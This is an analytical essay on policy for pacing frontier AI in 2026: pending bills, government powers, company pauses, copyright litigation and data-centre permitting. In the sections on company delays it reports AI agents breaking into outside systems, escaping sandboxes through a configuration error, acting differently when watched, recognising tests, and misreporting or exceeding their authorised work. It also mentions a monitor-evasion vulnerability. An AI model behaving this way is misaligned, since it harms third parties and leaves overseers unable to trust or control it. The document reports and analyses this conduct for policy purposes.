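By December, the proposed terms had become more favourable to the states. A revision of Trahan's later bill would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. Amodei, whose company had circulated a weaker bill in October, now wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, had argued that the October draft could make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release.

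Preemption would do little to speed up development now, because the state laws it would remove barely slow development. Companies would avoid some duplicated paperwork, such as tracking both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. The larger effect would be to stop states from passing a law closer to SB 1047. Such a law is a real possibility, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress.

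### The federal bills in December 2026

Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Two narrower bills are also relevant to the pace of AI development.

| Bill | Stage | Approval before release? | Power to limit development |
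|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Introduced in July, revised in November | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | July version: Commerce could suspend development if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Yes, a licence | Mainly through release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Tests before internal or public use; Commerce could block release | Yes, including limits on how fast capabilities grow |
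| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Introduced on 10 November | Security review of 30 days, or 60 with an extension | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced in July | No | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

The FRONTIER Act looks most like the state laws. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds heavier duties for companies that spend more on AI development. They would have to publish plans for managing severe risks and let independent organisations check them, but the act sets no binding federal safety standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes an emergency power in the July version that could have stopped research outright. It would have applied only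 in an extreme case, so it would not have affected most training runs.

Gottheimer and Lawler's MONITOR Act would make approval a routine step before release. How long companies waited would depend largely on the reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a different proposal, which would have CAISI test models, would mean little unless the agency had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster than a new industry of private ones. An understaffed regulator could cause long queues or approve models without examining them closely. Under the MONITOR Act, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, which would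 limit delays but could allow releases without a completed review.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills written to control the pace of AI development directly. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff could use them. CAISI could also require a company to set limits on how fast its AI capabilities grow, or on its research inputs, and enforce those limits. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule could clearly delay frontier development by more than 30 days, since it would bind every US developer at once and apply to internal work.

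Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though the power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. A company that defied an emergency order under the bill would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, enough to matter even to a frontier developer.

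Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but their 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

### Powers the government already has

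AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make US companies slow down with almost no preparation, for instance by ordering them to use all their compute for serving customers, which would leave none for training. It accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress, such as an agency that can force companies to admit auditors.

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's proposals argues that no existing law would let the government impose a slowdown. Agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and no statute mentions training runs or limits on capability. The commenter considers the two laws most likely to provide that power. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities, but its purpose is to increase production, and a slowdown would require data centres to produce less. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)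 looks weaker since the Supreme Court held 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that it does not authorise tariffs. Even with a valid power, the commenter adds, drafting a rule and collecting public comments usually takes 12 to 24 months, and a single judge could then suspend the rule.

The Institute for Law & AI calls the argument that the Defense Production Act can be used only to promote production, and not to restrict it, "legally dubious". It suggests that officials could in theory give scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous models, but it says this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. No administration has used the act's allocation power since the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government used related powers to speed up the supply of masks and ventilators.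 The institute's short answer to whether existing law could support a full licensing system is "no". Its analysis covers a version of the act that ran until September 2025, so any use now depends on renewal by Congress.

IEEPA is a poorer fit, whatever the tariff ruling implies, because it deals with foreign threats and with property in which foreigners have an interest. An American company training a model in Texas for its own use may involve neither. Export controls have a similar limit. The Commerce Department used them in June to take Fable off the market, but a ban on sharing a model with foreigners doesn't stop US citizens from training the next one. Export controls also generally don't cover software that a company has already published for anyone to download.

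Other readers reply that the government has been blocking models without clear legal authority, and that Congress can pass a law within days in an emergency. The first point is correct but limited. Officials could probably halt some training for a few weeks, the way they took Fable off the market, because a company might prefer to obey while its lawyers prepared a case. A six-month slowdown would be much harder to sustain, since the losses would soon justify a lawsuit that the government might well lose. AI Futures Project is therefore more convincing about a short emergency stop than about the lasting limits it mainly wants.

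The Defense Production Act also contains a power that would meet less resistance. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits over actions they take to carry out the agreements. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an agreement to pause, or to set a common pace for increasing the size of training runs. If the power is still in force, such an agreement could slow several developers at once without a new statute, but no company would have to sign it.

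## Voluntary commitments and delays chosen by companies

AI companies have sometimes slowed down, or promised to, without being legally required to. The Future of Life Institute made the best-known request for a voluntary slowdown in an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading developer agreed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

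OpenAI may have come close to doing what the letter asked without signing it. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If OpenAI had signed, campaigners could have credited the letter with a pause that would have happened anyway. The effect of any voluntary commitment is hard to judge for the same reason, because only the company knows what it would have done otherwise.

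In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. The models of that time could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but he also writes that more time would help the public decide how to use AI, and it would have helped with that in 2023 too.

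### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. None of the promises set a condition for training, and the one on testing set no result that would stop a release.

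*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This method probably understates compliance, since companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, but outsiders can't tell a company that does so from one that did nothing.

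Sixteen companies made stronger commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. By METR's count, 12 companies had published a framework by March 2025. The promise could in principle stop a training run, but each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. No signatory is known to have abandoned a model because of the promise.

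### How a company safety policy works

The Seoul frameworks follow a design that Anthropic introduced in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this design, a company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises specific safeguards for any model that has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to wait until they are.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, explains how Anthropic's safety levels apply to biological weapons. A model at the second level may give instructions for making one, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A model at the third level could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge, so Anthropic must improve its security and block dangerous answers. If it can't do so immediately, it has to weaken the model or postpone the release.

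In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed, even though he was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion and rivals were preparing their own models. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. The company's safety policy had worked as designed, and Anthropic released the model a few days late.

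OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold that affects development as well as release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this threshold for hacking. According to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI's rules then required stronger safeguards before development could resume.

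OpenAI still decides when the safeguards are good enough. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, the framework has also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, so the company could drop a safeguard when keeping it would be a competitive disadvantage.

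### Anthropic's pledge to stop

Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The company never publicly invoked this promise. In May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the third safety level, it added the required safeguards and released the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company also argued that tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the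 highest security standards alone.

Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Critics could also answer that Anthropic knew in 2023 it would have competitors, so a promise that lapses when they go faster was never much of a promise. Kaplan's argument is sound about the frontier, because a company that stops alone can delay it only by the length of its head start, as in the two-developer example. His argument is less convincing about the risk from Anthropic's own models, which a pause would reduce whatever competitors did.

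The wording of the pledge did not predict Anthropic's behaviour well. The company announced no pause in training while it was in force, but postponed a major training run nine months after dropping the pledge.

### What companies have delayed

| Delay | What had to wait | How long | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, from April 2026 | General release | Two months from its announcement | Dates of the announcement and the public launch |
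| OpenAI's summer pause | Training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's statements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Permanent, though a successor followed | The model never went on sale |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Training | At least six weeks | A securities filing that mentions the delay |

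Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public from April 2026, when it announced the preview version, until June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei counts the delay from February and says Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

That may overstate the delay, since any company needs some time to test and prepare a new model. A shortage of compute, which White House officials suspected and Anthropic denied, could also have contributed. Whatever the reason, the delay affected public release, and Anthropic's staff could use the model in their research in the meantime.

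Holding back a model may slow competitors that learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have older models to copy and might fall further behind the true frontier. ChinaTalk doesn't call this "pacing", because American capabilities would keep growing at the same speed.

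### OpenAI's pauses in training

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

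Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in early August that the company was also delaying Astra's release. Altman said the training pause would affect releases further off, and that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon, according to Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It later attributed the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its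 research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in the software. It fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this pause also covered "internal inference", meaning OpenAI's use of its frontier models for its own work. Researchers therefore lost their best AI tools while training was stopped, which does not seem to have happened during the summer pause or the hold on Mythos.

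Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, so even if all of OpenAI's research had stopped, the loss would have been below the 30-day threshold. The hold on the largest run is harder to assess, because OpenAI hasn't said when the run would have started. Condon dates the first halt to July, so the run may have waited for about a month. But smaller experiments continued, and OpenAI was probably not in the lead. In late September, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models. So the pauses probably delayed the frontier by very little.

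The new safeguards could delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company wants its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. Liu reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, with large differences between tasks. As an upper limit, if all of OpenAI's research compute had this overhead and compute grows fourfold a year, the loss would equal ln(1.2)/ln(4) years of growth, or about 48 days. If compute accounts for 20% to 40% of progress, the delay would be 10 to 19 days. The true figure should be lower because some research doesn't need this monitoring, but unlike a pause, the monitoring requires extra compute for as long as it continues.

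Outsiders have little evidence about whether the pauses achieved their purpose. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Liu also reports that some online commenters suspect AI companies will start citing safety to explain training runs that went badly. That is possible, but OpenAI had an obvious reason for this pause, since Hugging Face had already been attacked.

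### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after announcing its September pause, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and telling users what work it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

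This decision concerned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI said was not one of the models whose training it had paused. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor had been out for less than a month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks for an upgrade.

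Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so OpenAI might have withheld it even if nobody had been worried about AI risk. Still, the model was better in other respects and OpenAI could have sold it, and withholding it caused the company some embarrassment shortly before its annual developer conference.

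### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called six weeks "substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

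The share-sale filing is still the best outside evidence, though it can't confirm the original start date. Tech Trenches dates the filing to 26 October, so Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's announcement. The filing gives only one reason for the delay, to protect the model's weights better against theft, while the November announcement also cites work on alignment.

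Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 released in September and Fable 5.2 in early November. Those releases aren't evidence against the delay, because pretraining takes place long before a model goes on sale, and any effect on products would appear in 2027. The share price is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected no serious loss, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes.

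Amodei made two other commitments on the same day. Anthropic will hold back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Researchers may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work during that time. The exemption is sensible, but a single study can often improve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, so an outsider would need access to its internal records to check compliance.

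### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low.

The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues. To lose only two or three days out of 42, the company must keep working at 93% to 95% of its normal speed.

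A rougher calculation gives a longer delay, of 8 to 17 days for Anthropic. It assumes that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress and that research on them continues normally, while all progress that depends on larger training runs and data stops for six weeks. This overstates the delay, because much of that other progress would continue too. Anthropic can use the chips it had set aside for pretraining to run experiments or give existing models more reinforcement learning. When pretraining begins, the run can also use six more weeks of research, so the resulting model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

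Both estimates are below 30 days, and the effect on the frontier could be even smaller if a competitor is close behind. The low number depends on Anthropic being able to replace a pretraining run with other work for six weeks. If its next big improvement requires a new base model, and more reinforcement learning on the old one would help little, the delay would be closer to the full six weeks.

The less prominent 14-day wait could matter more than postponing one run, because it applies again to each new frontier model and so keeps researchers working with slightly older AI. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait in place as AI takes over more research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

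Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that wait delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All these figures are medians of wide ranges, and nobody can yet compare them with events. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, which gives it a reason to call small steps inadequate. But it rates the 14-day wait well above the more widely reported delay, so it isn't simply dismissing whatever Anthropic does.

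### The campaign to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of US frontier AI companies published an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development, though not for an immediate slowdown. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists 1,224 signatories, and the number later passed 1,300. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, read the letter as an argument that companies are close to automating AI research and that this would be dangerous, so governments should prepare a way to slow it down.

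OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Doing so required little of them, because OpenAI's statement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and the letter set no date or limit. The endorsements may still have made later requests easier, since a company that has accepted the principle of pacing can only argue about timing.

By September, Amodei thought the time had come to limit the pace of AI progress. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was speeding up AI research and that the Hugging Face hack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and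 limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. That promise has been hard to keep in full. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that evaluators don't get everything an employee would, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows the same conflict between giving evaluators access and protecting company information.

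Governments were less enthusiastic. Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes", and Xi Jinping described the proposed slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". Without government support, each company has a reason to wait for the others. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers, even if all its competitors agree that a slowdown would be safer. Companies could try to solve this by agreeing on a pace, but antitrust law makes that risky, and Amodei accepts that some agreements would need the government's help.

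In his second essay, published with the announcement of the pretraining delay, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, the waiting period and a power to block dangerous models. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The dispute is mainly about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, a slowdown by democratic countries might be enough.

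### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

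These deadlines, such as the one for having an auditor by the end of the year, make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises. But they concern supervision, and a company can meet them without delaying any training or release. An auditor who found a serious problem could cause a delay, though the company would still decide whether to act on it.

### How voluntary the delays were

No law ordered any of these delays, but companies had to consider the possible consequences of going ahead. Anthropic's hold on Mythos in April looks the most voluntary, because it came two months before the Commerce Department used export controls against the company, when no US agency had blocked a model release. Anthropic still had commercial reasons for caution, since a wave of cyberattacks carried out with its model would have damaged its reputation and invited lawsuits.

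OpenAI had less freedom. Its agents had already broken into another company's systems, so another attack could have brought legal claims from the victims and a harsher government response. Its own policy also required stronger safeguards for a model that might be at the Critical threshold. If that requirement was part of the framework OpenAI had published under California's SB 53, ignoring it could have broken the law. The fine would hardly have mattered to a company that lost $12.3 billion in three months, but evidence that it had violated its own safety rules could have been very damaging in court.

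The risk of a court order became more concrete on 28 September. thezvi reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to halt the development of ChatGPT until independent experts had approved its safeguards. In his motion, he used the companies' calls for regulation against them, arguing that they had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The motion can't explain the September pause, which had begun about a week earlier, and it came on the same day that OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI already knew that its agents had caused incidents at many organisations, so it could have expected legal trouble without the motion.

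Expected laws could also have influenced Anthropic's postponement, although none of the federal bills had passed. A company that thinks Congress will soon require a waiting period loses less by trying a short one first, and the experience may help it shape the law. Anthropic had also just become a public company, so it had to consider how investors would react if someone stole its model weights. These motives are compatible with real concern about safety, and outsiders can't measure how much each contributed.

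The clearest difference from regulation is that the company can change its mind. If Anthropic starts pretraining in December after all, it may have to explain itself to investors, but its commitment gives no regulator the power to make it wait until January. Tech Trenches gives the pause little credit because Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to end the pause.

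## Copyright suits and data-centre permits

Anthropic can end its own pause whenever it likes, but it can't reverse a copyright judgment or a refused building permit on its own. Copyright and planning law are far older than language models, but they could still slow frontier developers, because copyright law affects which text a company may train on and planning law affects where it can run its chips.

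### Fair use and training

To train a model on a book, a developer first has to copy it, and US copyright law normally requires the owner's permission. The main exception is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is easier to defend if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original instead of replacing it.

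A developer that loses a copyright suit usually owes damages, but a court can also order it to destroy infringing copies. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for such an order to cover models trained on its articles. Losing a model could slow a company far more than damages would, because the company would have to train a replacement without the disputed text. No frontier developer is known to have received such an order.

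Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. As Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains, Judge Alsup held that fair use allowed Anthropic to train on books it had obtained legally, but did not cover the permanent library it had assembled from pirate sites. Judge Chhabria found for Meta on the evidence in front of him, but warned that AI output could dilute the market for the originals and that authors with a better-developed case might win on that ground.

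Alsup's ruling gives developers a reason to pay for books, but not to stop training on them. Anthropic had begun buying books before the authors sued. According to the ruling, the company had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons, so it spent millions of dollars on printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Copyright law therefore changed how a frontier developer got its data. The change took money and staff time, but it is not known to have delayed any training run.

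### The $1.5 billion settlement

The pirated library could have cost Anthropic much more. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 works in the case. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors. A jury was unlikely to award the maximum for every book, but even a tenth of that total would have used up more than half of the new money. This was probably the closest that copyright has come to stopping a frontier developer.

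Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The court gave final approval in July 2026, though Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026) lists four instalments of the $1.5 billion settlement: $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million in each of September 2026 and September 2027. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion when it settled and $14 billion by February 2026, so the settlement fell from about 30% of a year's revenue to 11% in roughly six months. The same money would have bought about 55,000 H200 chips at the $27,000 each reported for Chinese buyers, enough for a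 useful training cluster in 2025. But Anthropic raised another $30 billion that February, so the settlement is unlikely to have kept it from buying chips it wanted.

Under the settlement, Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but not the models it trained on them. Silicon Canals (2026) points out that the deal leaves Alsup's ruling on training intact, although judges in other cases don't have to follow it.

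### ROSS and the suits against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. It took a stricter view and rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence. ROSS had trained its search engine for legal opinions on about 25,000 memos. A contractor had written these using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Westlaw, a rival product from Thomson Reuters. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court reasoned that ROSS's product did the same job as Westlaw, and that ROSS could have copied the freely available opinions but used the headnotes because that was easier. The court also counted harm to a growing market for headnotes as training data.

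That last point could matter to frontier developers, because both California judges had refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. If other courts follow the Third Circuit instead, every training licence a publisher sells will strengthen the case against developers who didn't buy one. But the court expressly distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, because the tool returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. The developer of a language model can also argue that, unlike ROSS, it had no free substitute for the books it copied.

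The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft should test these arguments on a frontier developer. The suits were still pending in November 2026, almost three years after the New York Times filed its case. OpenAI has trained several generations of models in that time.

ROSS closed in early 2021, more than five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A dispute that Anthropic could settle with a few months' revenue would destroy most start-ups, so copyright may reduce the number of developers more than it slows the leading ones. There is no public sign that copyright has delayed a training run at any leading developer, and METR found that data was not holding Anthropic back.

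### From a site to a working data centre

Replacing a data-centre site takes a company longer than buying different books, which it can do within weeks. The company usually starts with the local authority, which decides whether zoning allows the building. Environmental regulators then issue permits for air pollution from gas turbines and backup generators, and for rainwater that runs off the construction site. The grid operator must also study whether the network can carry the extra load, and the company may have to pay for upgrades. Without a grid connection, the finished building can't run chips unless the owner generates electricity on site, which usually requires another air permit.

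Amazon recently lost a site at the first of these steps in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about 233 data-centre buildings and got roughly 39% of its fiscal 2026 budget from them. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there, about four times its assessed value, because the zoning seemed to allow data centres. In late July it filed a plan for four buildings. Residents objected, and county officials disagreed with Amazon about what the zoning allowed. In October, Amazon promised never to build data centres on the land. It chose not to sue, so no court has decided which reading was right.

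xAI began training models at its Memphis data centre a year before it got an air permit. In 2024 it took over an empty factory, which spared it much of the usual planning process, and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running about four months after work began. The grid couldn't supply enough power fast enough, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines were exempt for their first year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025. The county health department granted a permit for 15 of them that July. The permit rules delayed xAI very little, and people nearby lived with the exhaust in the meantime.

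### Counting the blocked projects

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research group that tracks local opposition, counts at least 75 US projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. These were worth about $130 billion, roughly the same as the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's second-quarter figures as 45 projects and $68 billion.

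Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news outlet, uses a narrower definition, counting only projects that developers cancelled after local opposition. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports at least 20 such cancellations in the first quarter, representing $41.7 billion of investment and at least 3.5 gigawatts of demand. The largest was Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt site in Florida. Its developers had promised their own water supply and buildings hidden from the road, but they withdrew after losing a planning vote. By the end of September, Heatmap Pro's total for the year had reached $260 billion, half of it from the previous three months, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

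The two datasets can't be added together, and they show different trends. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, while Heatmap Pro's cancellations kept rising. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion of investment was halted in the third quarter, about half of Heatmap Pro's figure. Press reports blur the definitions further. For instance, Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) says towns "stopped" $130 billion of construction in the first quarter, but that figure, from Data Center Watch, includes projects that were only delayed.

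Heatmap Pro considers its total an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. But such totals more likely exaggerate the loss, because many proposed data centres would never have been built anyway. In Texas, companies have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new load to a grid whose record peak is a little over 90. The state's chief utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that much of that load would never come. Some of the requests are duplicates for the same project, and cancelling a duplicate doesn't reduce the computing power that gets built.

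### Moratoria in New York and Texas

More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data-centre construction, by Jefferson Public Radio's count. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Few of these limits are permanent. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that courts would almost certainly strike down an absolute ban on a legal use of land, so local governments prefer to pause construction while they write new rules.

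Two states have gone further.

| Measure | What it stopped | For how long | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July 2026 | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Up to a year | Applications that were already complete |
| Texas grid pause, August 2026 | Grid studies and new connections for sites of 75 megawatts or more | At least 117 days | Sites with their own power or outside the main Texas grid |
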